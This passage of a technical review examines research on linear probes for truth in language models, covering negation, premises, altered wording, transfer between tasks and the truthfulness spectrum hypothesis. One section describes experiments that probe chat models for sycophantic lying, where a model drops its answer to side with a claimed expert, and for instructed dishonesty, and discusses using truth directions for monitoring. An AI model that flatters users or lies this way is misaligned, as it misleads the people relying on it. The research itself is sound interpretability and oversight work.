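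This order makes sense if t_P represents the stored fact and t_G the model's assessment of the sentence, since a model can't apply "not" to a fact before retrieving it. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) suggests similar timing. It reports that attention carries information about "not" to the position of the negated word in early and middle layers, and that later layers play little role. The model could therefore have both the fact and the "not" available to combine by the middle of the network.

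However, depth can't be the whole explanation, because most of Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed on denials even though they read layers at or near the end of LLaMA 30b. If that model goes through the same stages, it seems not to complete them. The differences between models described above may partly reflect how far each model gets through these stages.

Poulis and colleagues also compared the truth directions from different layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. For the tasks with one or two cities, the direction changed sharply in the middle layers and then stayed fairly constant. For one- and two-step arithmetic, it changed similarly at the layer where AUROC jumped. For three-step arithmetic and the longer counts, it changed gradually and never stabilized.

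### Asking whether the statement is correct

The experiments so far in this section used bare statements. Poulis and colleagues also put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, and trained new probes at the final colon. For the tasks with one or two locations, the new truth directions were almost at right angles to those for bare statements. Other wordings of the question, such as asking whether the statement was TRUE or FALSE, produced directions close to one another.

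The angle between two probes is a poor guide to whether they measure the same thing, which makes this weak evidence of two separate truth signals. Suppose that u, a and b are orthogonal unit vectors, where u is a shared truth direction and the activations barely vary along a and b. Probes along u + 3a and u + 3b would give nearly identical scores, yet their cosine similarity would be only 1/10.

The question changes which direction works best, but by less than the angles between directions suggest. Transfer is a better test than those angles. On statements that affirm or deny a location, probes trained on bare statements did much worse on the prompted versions in some layers but not others. Arithmetic probes declined less, and only the counting tasks showed a large gap in every layer.

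Several control experiments help explain the change. Ending the prompt with a period instead of a colon made very little difference. Removing the word "Answer" but keeping the question left the truth direction close to the one for bare statements. Keeping "Answer:" but replacing the question with "Read the following sentence." or a meaningless phrase shifted the direction, though less than a real question did. The full effect therefore needs both the question and the cue to answer it.

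One natural explanation is that the model is preparing its reply at "Answer:", so a probe there partly detects the coming "yes" or "no". Poulis and colleagues did not compare their probes with the models' replies, so this is untested. But it would fit their finding that the question delayed the signal for one- and two-step arithmetic. AUROC jumped at a particular layer with bare equations, but rose gradually and peaked only in the final layers when the question was included.

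It might also explain why asking about correctness improved some kinds of transfer. In layer 25, a probe trained on bare one-step equations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on bare statements about one or two locations, which rose to 1.0 when the prompts asked about correctness. A probe trained on two-step equations transferred only weakly without a question, but reached 0.96 with one. If a correct sum and a correct statement about Lyon both lead the model to answer "yes", a probe that detects the coming reply will work on both, even if the model checked them in different ways. Better transfer between questions is therefore weaker evidence of a shared signal for the truth of the input than the same transfer between bare statements. In the Gemma models, by contrast, asking mainly improved transfer from the counting tasks to the simpler ones.

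### Counting and multi-step arithmetic

In layer 25, a probe trained on affirmed locations worked well on denied locations and on pairs of locations, but transferred poorly to longer counts. Training on counts over two cities, a more complex task, didn't fix this. That probe was almost perfect on its own task, but its AUROC on counts over five cities was only 0.57, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five-city counts. In arithmetic, a probe trained on two-step equations likewise scored below 0.65 on three-step ones.

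To find out where the difficulty begins, Poulis and colleagues trained probes on lists of three and four cities. Most of the drop in performance came at three cities, with little further change at four or five. With two cities, a model can check that exactly two are in Spain by checking that both are, but with three it needs to count. The harder statements are also longer, but if length were the main cause of the drop, performance should have kept falling from three cities to five. For arithmetic, length and difficulty still increase together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

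Poulis and colleagues argue that the failed transfer to five-city counts can't be due to a lack of ability in the model, because a probe trained on that task reaches an AUROC of 0.82. That score doesn't rule out a lack of ability. A model with only a rough sense of how many of the five cities are in Spain could reject a claim of five when the answer is one, and a probe could pick up that estimate. The researchers didn't analyze the models' answers, so it is unclear whether the models can count these lists at all in a single reading. If they can't, they have no reliable judgment for a probe to detect, and the result is mainly about what the models can work out rather than whether they represent truth in a shared way.

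The truth direction also explains less of the variation between activations as the city tasks get harder. In layer 25, its share was 17% for single locations, 3.3% for counts over two cities and 1.1% for counts over five. A probe can still work when the share is small. For one-step arithmetic the share was 1.0%, yet correct and incorrect equations separated clearly.

The boundary at counting appeared in all four models, but the largest has only 9 billion parameters, and none is a reasoning model, trained to work through problems step by step before answering. More capable models did better on denials, so they might do better on counts too. The probes were also limited to the last token. A model that keeps a running count might store part of the result at the positions of the individual cities, or in a form that no single direction captures.

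### Premises that come before the statement

Other statements in the input can also change whether a probe classifies a statement as true. Some of this sensitivity is appropriate. If the input includes an earlier claim that December is a summer month in New York, a model could reasonably treat "In New York, days are shortest in December" as false for the rest of that text. But an unrelated sentence shouldn't affect the classification.

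In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of context on two sizes of Llama 2 and two versions of OLMo-7b. Each input contained one or more premises followed by a hypothesis. In one dataset the hypotheses were answers to school science questions, and in the other they described a picture that the model couldn't see. The researchers affirmed or denied each sentence by calling it "correct" or "incorrect". They trained some probes on hypotheses alone and others on hypotheses that followed affirmed premises.

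The table gives the average probability of truth that logistic regression probes on Llama2-7b assigned to hypotheses, at each probe's most accurate layer. The last column compares the effect of an unrelated premise with that of a relevant, affirmed one. A value of 1 means both changed the probability by the same amount on average.

| Dataset | Training data | Supporting premise affirmed | Supporting premise denied | Contradicting premise denied | Contradicting premise affirmed | Relative effect of an unrelated premise |
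|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Hypotheses alone | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| Science | With premises | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Pictures | Hypotheses alone | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 1.11 |
| Pictures | With premises | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.72 |

On the science questions, even a probe trained without premises responded to them in the right way. At every layer of this model, any probe that did better than guessing was sensitive to the premises. A truth direction found on isolated statements therefore reflects both what the model learned in training and what the current text asserts.

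The picture descriptions show a failure similar to the one with "not". With the probe trained on hypotheses alone, a supporting description raised the hypothesis's score slightly more when the description was presented as incorrect (0.71) than as correct (0.67). The probe seems to have responded to the mention of a scene but not to the denial. However, the wording of a hypothesis in this dataset often reveals its label, which may explain some of the separation between supported and contradicted hypotheses.

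Unrelated premises changed the output of the probes trained on hypotheses alone about as much as relevant ones did. On the science questions, a premise with its letters replaced by random characters had a relative effect of 1.04. These figures are weaker evidence against the probes than they seem, because they average the size of each change regardless of direction, so random fluctuations count in full. Relevant premises also moved the output in a consistent direction, and the averages don't show whether unrelated ones did. But fluctuations of this size would still be a serious problem for someone using a probe on real text.

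Schouten and colleagues also changed the activations of Llama2-13b directly. In layers 8 to 14, they moved an affirmed premise toward "false" along a probe's direction, then scored the hypothesis along the same direction. Scores fell by up to about ten percentage points for hypotheses the premise supported and rose for those it contradicted. A statement's position along the truth direction therefore affects the position of a related statement. They measured this effect only in the model's activations, not in its answers.

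In *How Context Shapes Truth*, another study of context, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) appear to measure the truth direction but may not. They instructed four models to support or refute a statement, with and without an accompanying passage. For each statement, they subtracted the activation just before a false completion from the one just before a true completion. They then measured the angle between the differences obtained with and without the passage. The two differences were nearly at right angles in early layers and became more similar in the middle layers. In three of the models, the angle widened again when the passage contradicted what the models had learned.

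However, the angle doesn't depend on which completion is true. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" for a statement would reverse both differences and leave the angle between them unchanged. The measurement therefore shows how context changes the contrast between preparing to support a statement and preparing to refute it. That contrast may involve truth, but it would exist even in a model with no information about which statements are true.

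### Unfamiliar wording

A probe may fail on a new kind of statement because the model no longer represents true and false statements differently, or because the difference lies along another direction. To distinguish these cases, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained new linear probes on the altered statements. These probes could find another direction at that layer if true and false statements still separated clearly along it.

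They took four datasets, including Azaria and Mitchell's, and altered the statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, changing the word order to resemble Yoda's, or translating them into French or Spanish. They also tested denials. To measure how unfamiliar a statement of N tokens was to a model, they used its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log P(token | earlier tokens))

Perplexity is higher for less predictable text. A model that gives every token in a statement a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10 on that statement. The researchers fitted a line relating AUROC to average perplexity. A steep downward slope means the separation between true and false statements worsens quickly as the wording becomes less familiar.

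For Llama-3.1-8B, every method had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original statements from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset. AUROC fell as perplexity rose, with slopes of −0.43 for a small neural network, −0.46 for a linear probe and −0.64 for asking the model directly whether the statement was correct. The decline in the model's own answers suggests that altering the statements made it worse at recognizing the truth and did not just move the signal. The decline was about as steep on multiple-choice questions that the model normally answered correctly as on the full set, so the problem wasn't limited to facts it didn't know.

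Denials were an exception. They had no higher perplexity than affirmations, and probes trained on them worked just as well. This agrees with the two-direction model, in which denials have a clear truth direction of their own, t_G − t_P. The result doesn't show that affirmations and denials share a signal, because each probe was tested only on the kind of statement it was trained on.

Translation fits the paper's main explanation less well. It reduced AUROC more than the other alterations did for a given change in perplexity. But it did not measurably raise perplexity, so unfamiliar wording, at least as measured by perplexity, can't explain the drop.

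Slopes should also be compared between models with caution, because a slope depends on how much perplexity rises as well as how much AUROC falls. If typos raise a larger model's perplexity less, the same loss of AUROC will produce a steeper slope. For the neural network probe on Azaria and Mitchell's statements, the slope was steepest for Llama-3.1-70B (−1.53) and flattest for Gemma-3 4B (−0.07). But when the researchers asked the models directly, the slope was flatter for the 70-billion-parameter Llama than for the 8-billion-parameter one (−0.37 against −0.64).

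A flat slope can also mean that a probe never worked. Haller and colleagues left the smallest Llama out of their comparison of model sizes because its AUROC was only 0.59 before any alteration. The linear probes for Gemma-3 4B had slopes of 0.00 on all four datasets, with standard errors of 0.00. Such exact values look more like failed probe training than robust knowledge, and they cast some doubt on Gemma's apparent robustness elsewhere.

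The choice of layer may also exaggerate the losses, because the researchers selected the best layer using the original statements and kept it for the altered ones. Poulis and colleagues found that the truth signal appears later when a statement takes more work to check. If misspelled or reordered sentences also take more work, some of the missing signal may be in a later layer that the new probes did not use.

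## Whether different kinds of truth share a direction

A direction that separates true from false statements about cities may not do so for ethics, fiction or a model's own mistakes. The best early evidence for a shared direction came from Marks and Tegmark, whose probes transferred from number comparisons to statements about Spanish vocabulary. Wording can't explain that result, because in *How High Is 0.6?* a classifier that used only the words of the comparisons scored 0.49 on the vocabulary statements, while the published probes for two sizes of Llama 2 scored 0.97. But both kinds of statement are short and simple, and researchers who studied more varied tasks reached opposite conclusions.

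### Training on many tasks at once

Liu, Chen and colleagues argue for a shared direction in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024). They first trained a probe on Llama-2-7b-chat with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The probe was 82% accurate on other TruthfulQA questions but only 54% accurate on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. They then trained on 41 datasets covering 14 tasks, and accuracy on the same eight datasets rose to about 70%, even though these came from three tasks not used in training: completing a story or sentence, answering short questions and summarizing. Accuracy generally increased with the number of training tasks, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. These results suggest that the first probe relied on cues specific to TruthfulQA, and that more varied training data made such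 cues less useful.

The probe's advantage over asking the model directly varied between models. Asking Llama-2-7b-chat whether each answer was correct gave 65% accuracy. The probe was more accurate than asking by one percentage point on the 13-billion-parameter version and by 18 points on Mistral-7B. Some of the transfer may also reflect writing style, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the false answers. GPT-4 Turbo's style can't explain the 73% accuracy on one story-completion dataset, because the wrong endings came with that dataset.

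Liu and colleagues' probe takes the outputs of selected attention heads from across the layers, joined into one long list of numbers, so it also isn't a direction in the residual stream. Probes trained on the residual stream were at least three points less accurate.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, ran a similar test on the residual stream at a single layer. They trained probes either on TruthfulQA alone or on several datasets at once, and tested them on datasets left out of training: science questions, common-sense questions and claims to fact-check. These are some of the average AUROCs:

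| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA alone | Trained on several datasets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.66 | 0.91 |

For Mistral-7B, the TruthfulQA probe tended to rank wrong answers above right ones, but training on several datasets produced a direction that worked well on another dataset. The GPT-2 models gained little from this, but they are smaller than the other models and also not instruction-tuned, so the cause is unclear. The averages also leave out the HaluEval dataset, where TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47.

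### Whether the model's own answers are correct

Liu and Cho and their colleagues gave models right and wrong answers to read. The studies most often cited against a shared direction instead test whether a probe can detect when the model's own answer is correct.

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let four models answer questions freely on ten datasets. Probing the tokens that contained the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut, worked much better than probing the end of the reply. For Mistral-7b-instruct on math problems, it raised the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.92.

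Orgad and colleagues then tested each probe on the other datasets. Most transfers had an AUROC above 0.5, partly because the researchers flipped values below 0.5, counting 0.3 as 0.7. The transferred probes rarely did better than a simple measure of confidence, the lowest score the model gave to any token of its answer. The exceptions were mostly transfers between tasks that require similar skills, such as recalling facts or common-sense reasoning. The researchers conclude that models have several "skill-specific" ways of encoding truthfulness.

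The comparison with confidence shows that transferred probes add little in practice, but it is weaker evidence against a shared signal. If one internal estimate of correctness influenced both the probe's score and the model's confidence, the probe would add nothing to the confidence measure even though the estimate was shared. As explained earlier, transfer tests also cannot show whether different mechanisms produce the signals.

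Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, used seven datasets, including general knowledge, biology and math. Their main results are for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and pairs with higher similarity transferred better (a correlation of 0.59). They also trained sparse probes, which use as few of the 3,584 numbers in an activation as possible. Most pairs of sparse probes shared less than 15% of the numbers they used. This is weak evidence of separate signals, because when several numbers carry the same information, which of them a sparse probe uses may be almost arbitrary.

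Their performance tests are more convincing. Probes trained on six datasets did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on it directly. A more elaborate classifier that could send different inputs to 16 small networks did no better. Azizian and colleagues also built probes for the seventh dataset by combining the other six directions, using its labels to choose the best weights, but these also did worse than the directly trained probe. If all seven directions contained a strong common component, some combination of six should have recovered it.

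Yet a single probe trained on all seven datasets was only slightly worse than the seven specialized ones, so one direction can work for every task, at least when all the tasks are in the training data. Adding the seven separate directions together worked about as well. Azizian and colleagues take this as further evidence that the directions are independent, since overlapping ones would interfere with each other.

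Probes might transfer less well between subjects on a model's own answers than on supplied ones, because a model can give a wrong answer that nothing in its activations marks as wrong. A probe can then predict the error only from indirect cues, such as how obscure the question is. Those cues will differ between biology and arithmetic even if the model has a single signal for truth. Difficulty also matters, as Poulis and colleagues found that transfer broke down once a statement required counting.

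A probe that transfers successfully may still not be detecting correctness. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) examines cases where an answer's correctness conflicts with the model's later judgment of it. The component of the probes that transferred best was more closely associated with the judgment than with correctness. That component could be a shared signal of what the model estimates to be true, or it could reflect the model's commitment to an answer.

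How well a probe transfers between datasets also depends on the model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), correctness probes for a Llama model kept 81% of their advantage over guessing the more common label when moved between three datasets, while probes for a Gemma model and a Qwen model kept none. A study of one or two models could therefore support either a shared direction or separate ones.

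### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that both sides are right. They propose that a model has truth directions that range from general to specific, and that a probe trained on one kind of statement picks up a mixture of them.

They collected five kinds of true and false claims:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
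| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level. |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. |
| Ethical | "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong", said of a described action. |

They presented the claims as if Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had made them, averaged the layer 33 activations over each claim's tokens, and trained logistic regression probes on those averages.

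Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the false claims in the first four sets by negating true ones. Some of these negations only add "not", so a probe could partly succeed by treating "not" as a sign of falsehood. But the ethical examples come from an older dataset, in which "This is not wrong" can be true or false, depending on the action described. Transfer to and from that set suggests that the probes detect more than the style of Gemini's negations.

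The researchers also built two sets of lies. For the sycophantic set, they asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and related subjects and recorded its answers. They then repeated the questions, adding a message from a user who claimed relevant expertise and favored a particular answer. They counted a reply as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer for the user's. In the honest replies used for comparison, the user favored the model's original answer, so a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting agreement.

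The expectation-inverted set puts Azaria and Mitchell's statements after the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". Because the user expects false statements here, the researchers labeled those honest and the true ones dishonest.

Probes trained on the five kinds of truth did little better than chance on both sets, with AUROCs of about 0.55. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted set scored about 0.28 on the ordinary claims, which is below chance. But a probe trained on these seven sets and three existing deception tests did about as well on each dataset as the best specialized probe.

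The two failures need different explanations. The score of 0.28 results largely from how the researchers labeled the expectation-inverted statements. If they had labeled those statements by literal truth, the same probe would have scored about 0.72 on the ordinary claims.

Interpreting the sycophancy result depends on whether the model was lying. An expert's opinion is evidence, so the model may have changed its assessment along with its answer. It switched in only 8.5% of cases, and less often when its first answer was confident or correct, but the same pattern would be expected if it had been persuaded. Restricting the set to questions the model had first answered correctly made little difference. On those questions, a probe for objective truth should have flagged the switched answers, but a probe for the model's current assessment would not necessarily have done so. A probe trained on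 the sycophantic set itself scored above 0.95, so the activations do distinguish the switched answers. The difference could reflect a lie, or only the conflict between the user's answer and the one the model would otherwise have given.

### What transfer and joint training can show

Ying and colleagues point out that a probe's failure to transfer from one kind of truth to another doesn't disprove a common direction. For example, a probe trained on affirmations can fail on denials even when another direction works on both.

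The success of the joint probe is weaker evidence for a common signal than it appears. Suppose the ten datasets had ten entirely separate truth signals. Let δ₁ be the average activation for honest statements in the first dataset minus the average for dishonest ones, and define δ₂ to δ₁₀ in the same way. A direction w ranks honest statements higher on average in every dataset if

w·δ₁ = 1, w·δ₂ = 1, …, w·δ₁₀ = 1.

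These are ten equations with 8,192 unknowns, one for each number in the activation. They have a solution unless one of the differences is a linear combination of the others. A joint direction is therefore almost guaranteed to exist, and only the variation within each group could make it a poor classifier. The good performance of Azizian and colleagues' joint probe is limited evidence for the same reason.

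The joint probe works on both ordinary facts and the expectation-inverted set, so the instruction to be dishonest must change how the model represents the statements. If it didn't, the reversed labels would make the difference between statements labeled true and false point in exactly the opposite direction from the one for ordinary facts, and no single direction could work on both. The joint direction can't be a direction for literal truth, because it ranks false statements above true ones after that instruction. For ordinary facts and this set, it could just as well track whether a statement is what the prompt asked for.

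A better test of a common signal is to leave one kind of statement out of the probe's training data and then test the probe on it. A probe that adds up separate signals would work on the kinds it was trained on but not on a new one.

### A better measure of similarity

As explained earlier, the angle between two probes can mislead, because ordinary cosine similarity gives full weight to directions along which activations barely vary. Ying and colleagues instead use Mahalanobis cosine similarity. For two probe directions u and v, it is

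cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) · √(vᵀΣv))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, a table of how much each number varies and how each pair varies together.

Take a model with only two numbers per activation, which vary independently with variances of 9 and 0.01. Let u = (1, 3) and v = (1, −3). The ordinary cosine similarity is

(1 − 9) / (√10 · √10) = −0.8

so the probes seem almost opposite. The Mahalanobis version multiplies each term by the corresponding variance:

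(9·1 − 0.01·9) / (9·1 + 0.01·9) = 8.91/9.09 = 0.98

The probes differ only in how they use the second number, which hardly varies, so they rank statements in almost the same order. Mahalanobis cosine similarity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data.

Ying and colleagues compared each probe with one trained on the test dataset. Mahalanobis similarity between the two probes explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, while ordinary cosine similarity explained 56%. For example, the probes for definitional and empirical truth had a cosine similarity near zero, but the definitional probe had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical claims.

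Angles alone are weak evidence that a model represents different kinds of truth separately. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly perpendicular directions for school science questions and high-school biology in two small models, with cosine similarities below 0.15, and infers that models keep different notions of correctness apart. Yet directions from the science questions selected answers in related subjects better than the models' own probabilities did.

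Mahalanobis similarity also allows for asymmetric transfer, because its covariance matrix Σ comes from the test data. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), an error-detection probe trained on judging whether one sentence follows from another scored 0.897 on trivia questions that the model had answered incorrectly. A probe trained on the trivia questions scored 0.573 on the sentence task. Ordinary cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't predict this gap.

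The 0.98 itself is not evidence about truth. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, found nearly the same relationship for probes that classify gender (0.98) and for general language tasks (0.94). They also derived it mathematically. Let s be the gap between a probe's average scores for true and false statements, divided by the standard deviation of scores within each group. If the groups are equally large and their scores follow bell curves, then

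AUROC = Φ(s/√2) and cos_Σ ≈ s/√(4 + s²)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. The second formula assumes that the probe trained on the test dataset separates the groups very well. When s is 0, the similarity is 0 and the AUROC is 0.5. When s is 1 they are 0.45 and 0.76, and when s is 2 they are 0.71 and 0.92. These points lie almost on a straight line. The relationship weakens for difference-of-means probes, where R² falls to 0.79. The similarity also can't predict transfer to a new kind of lie in advance, since calculating it requires a probe trained on labeled examples of that lie.

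The criticism of angles as a measure of similarity between probes leaves much of Azizian and colleagues' case intact, because their probes also failed to transfer.

### Removing directions one at a time

To show that general and specific directions coexist, Ying and colleagues removed directions from the activations and checked what remained. Removing a direction w from an activation h means subtracting the part of h that lies along it:

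h′ = h − ((w·h)/(w·w))·w

Afterward, every activation has a score of zero along w.

In the first stage, the researchers isolated general directions by training a probe on all the datasets, removing its direction, training another on what was left, and repeating the process. This produced five directions at right angles to one another, each fairly accurate on every dataset. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical claims to 100% on a test of lying about insider trading. The researchers then removed directions shared by smaller groups of datasets, such as the definitional, empirical and fictional claims.

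In the second stage, they trained probes on one dataset at a time, using the activations that remained. These probes were still accurate on their own dataset but mostly close to chance on the others.

Five general directions can come from fewer than five truth signals. Suppose truth moves activations along (1, 1) and a probe finds the direction (1, 0). Removing that direction leaves a difference between true and false statements along (0, 1), so a second probe finds another "truth direction" at right angles to the first, although there is only one signal. The researchers acknowledge that this procedure isn't ideal for erasing information, and use it because it yields many directions.

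The specific directions are also ambiguous, because a direction that classifies only fictional claims might represent fictional truth or a quirk in how Gemini wrote those claims. Their apparent specificity also depends on how many shared directions were removed in the first stage. The paper's main text describes removing 14, while an appendix refers to 21.

Ying and colleagues also used a stronger method called LEACE, which changes activations as little as possible while ensuring that no linear probe can recover a given label. They erased one kind of truth, retrained probes on the others, and tested transfer again. The retrained probes remained accurate on their own kind but transferred to only some of the others, and which transfers failed depended on which kind they had erased. This selective pattern is the best evidence for directions of intermediate generality, because a single shared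 signal plus quirks of each dataset would not obviously produce it.

### Chat training and steering

Ying and colleagues also compared chat models with their base versions, which have learned only to predict text. They trained probes on every kind of truth except ethical truth and tested them on sycophantic lying. The AUROC was 0.74 for the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, compared with 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, for the chat versions. The researchers suggest that training a model for conversation moves its representations of sycophantic lies away from those of other falsehoods, and that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

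The Llama models show the change, but two Qwen models showed it only when the researchers penalized large probe weights more heavily, so the result is somewhat fragile. The change also doesn't show what causes sycophancy. If conversational training makes models more willing to accept a user's opinion as evidence, their switched answers would look less like falsehoods to a probe, which would produce the same drop.

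To see whether the directions affect answers, the researchers steered Llama-8B on 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured the change in

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer).

The specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. If the logarithms are natural, these changes multiply the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 1.05 and 0.93, respectively. The specific directions worked mainly by making wrong answers less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, but the wrong one more so. Effects were smallest where the model had initially preferred the wrong answer, so steering mostly reinforced or weakened answers the model already favored.

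Ying and colleagues conclude that general directions may be useful for monitoring but not for changing behavior. Their experiment is too limited to establish this, because the effects are small, they report no comparison with random directions, and they steered only one model at one layer. The training data for the general direction also included sycophantic lies, while the test was purely factual. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered the difference even more, so the general direction may have lowered it because it contained part of the sycophancy direction. Marks and Tegmark's interventions are evidence against this conclusion, since their directions for statements about cities changed a model's verdicts on Spanish vocabulary.

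### Statements that are neither true nor false

All of these studies sort statements into two groups. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which a model has no basis for judging. They mixed these with true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, and tested 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

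Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified statements about invented subjects as true or false, even though they could abstain. A high score from an ordinary truth probe is therefore poor evidence that the model has any information about the subject.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then trained three probes, each separating one group from the other two. The best version also selected which tokens to use instead of relying on the last one. The "true" and "false" directions were much closer to independent than to opposite, scoring 1.93 on a scale where 1 means a single axis and 2 means two fully distinct directions. The researchers argue that the directions should be exact opposites if truth and falsehood are two ends of one axis.

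This is good evidence of a third signal, but it doesn't show that truth and falsehood lie on different axes. Suppose a model has only two signals, t and k. The value of t is +1 for true statements, −1 for false ones and 0 for those that are neither. The value of k is 1 if the subject is familiar and 0 if not.

| Statement | t | k | "True" probe, t + k | "False" probe, −t + k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
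| True, about a real city | +1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| False, about a real city | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| About an invented city | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each probe identifies its own group perfectly. If t and k are perpendicular and equal in length, the two probes are also perpendicular, even though truth and falsehood are exact opposites along t. The "neither" signal could just be unfamiliarity with the names.

Models are more likely to be right about familiar things, so a probe trained to detect whether a model's own answers are correct could rely on a familiarity signal. It could then work across general-knowledge datasets but fail on arithmetic, where familiarity is less relevant. That pattern would resemble the clusters found by Orgad, Azizian and their colleagues without requiring several kinds of truth signal.

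### What would count against a spectrum

The main weakness of the spectrum view is that it fits nearly all of these results. Its supporters can count successful transfer as evidence of general directions and failed transfer as evidence of specific ones, so the view is testable only if it rules out some possible results.

This view predicts that a probe trained on enough kinds of statement will work on a kind it wasn't trained on. It would count against the view if adding more kinds to the training data never improved performance on new ones. For answers that researchers supply, the prediction has held up in several models with at least a billion parameters. Transfer among Ying and colleagues' five kinds of truth also supports it. Azizian and colleagues found no such generalization for the models' own answers, so the evidence for a general direction is much stronger for input truth than for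 output correctness. Ying and colleagues could test their view more strictly by leaving out each of their ten datasets in turn, especially the sycophantic lies.

A direction specific to fictional truth should also work on fictional statements that people have written independently. If it worked only on the statements Gemini generated, it would reflect something about that dataset rather than fictional truth. Until someone runs this test, a single shared signal combined with dataset quirks remains a serious alternative to the spectrum, although the selective failures after erasure are evidence against that explanation.

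Researchers should also run the same erasure procedure on properties other than truth. Ying and colleagues suggest that sentiment and toxicity might form spectra too. If almost any property did, the spectrum would reflect how linear probes behave across datasets and would be little evidence of how models represent truth in particular.

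## How training on text can produce a truth signal

Language models learn only to predict the next token, from text without truth labels, so it isn't obvious why they should separate true statements from false ones. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which holds that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If so, a model that detects one falsehood can better predict the next statement.

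### What a model gains by detecting a falsehood

Take a made-up passage that begins "The capital of Australia is Sydney. The capital of Turkey is". People often mistake each country's largest city for its capital. Suppose that nine-tenths of such passages come from careful writers, who are always right, and the rest from careless writers, who name the largest city half the time. A model that ignores the first sentence should give "Istanbul" a probability of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. But only a careless writer would have written "Sydney", so a model that uses the first sentence should give "Istanbul" a probability of 0.5.

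Training penalizes a model by −log₂ P bits, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If "Istanbul" comes next, detecting the first error cuts the penalty from 4.32 bits to 1. Averaged over all passages, including the many with no errors, using the first sentence cuts the penalty by about a quarter, from 0.286 bits to 0.217.

A model could learn that a passage that names Sydney as Australia's capital is more likely to name Istanbul as Turkey's, but it would need a separate association for every pair of errors. A single internal variable for whether the passage is reliable would cover all the pairs.

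The evidence that real text has this structure is weak. In *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), annotators recorded whether each event mentioned in a collection of articles had happened. Ravfogel and colleagues analyzed 71,274 of these events and found that 2.1% had not happened. Pairs of such events appeared in the same article about twice as often as they would by chance. But the annotators relied solely on the text, so an event counted as "false" if the article said it didn't happen, even though a statement such as "The army did not surrender" can be true. The result therefore shows that denials cluster together, but not that falsehoods do.

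There is better evidence that next-token training can teach a model which text to rely on. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions that referred to famous people by aliases, and on definitions saying who each alias was. Definitions that began with one random string always agreed with the answers, and those that began with another never did. When the researchers trained the model on new definitions, it relied more on those that began with the reliable string. The effect was small, though, and ordinary text rarely contains such clear markers of reliability.

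### A transformer with one layer

To find out how a model could compute such a variable, Ravfogel and colleagues built a toy world of four-token sequences, such as "France Paris Japan Tokyo". Each subject (France, Japan) has one correct attribute (Paris, Tokyo). With probability ρ, both attributes in a sequence are correct. Otherwise, both are random. A model that detects a false first attribute can't predict the second, but it can avoid betting heavily on the correct one. With very many possible attributes, the average saving is

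H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

This is 1 bit if half the sequences are true, but only 0.08 bits if 99% are.

The toy transformer has one attention head and a normalization step, but no feedforward block. Attention gives equal weight to every token so far. Each token has its own input coordinate, e, and its own output coordinate, u, which determines how likely the model is to predict that token next. Training adjusts only a matrix W, which determines what attention adds to the activation for each token it reads. If all the learned coefficients are 1, the result is:

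W·e_France = −e_France + u_Paris

W·e_Paris = e_France − u_Paris

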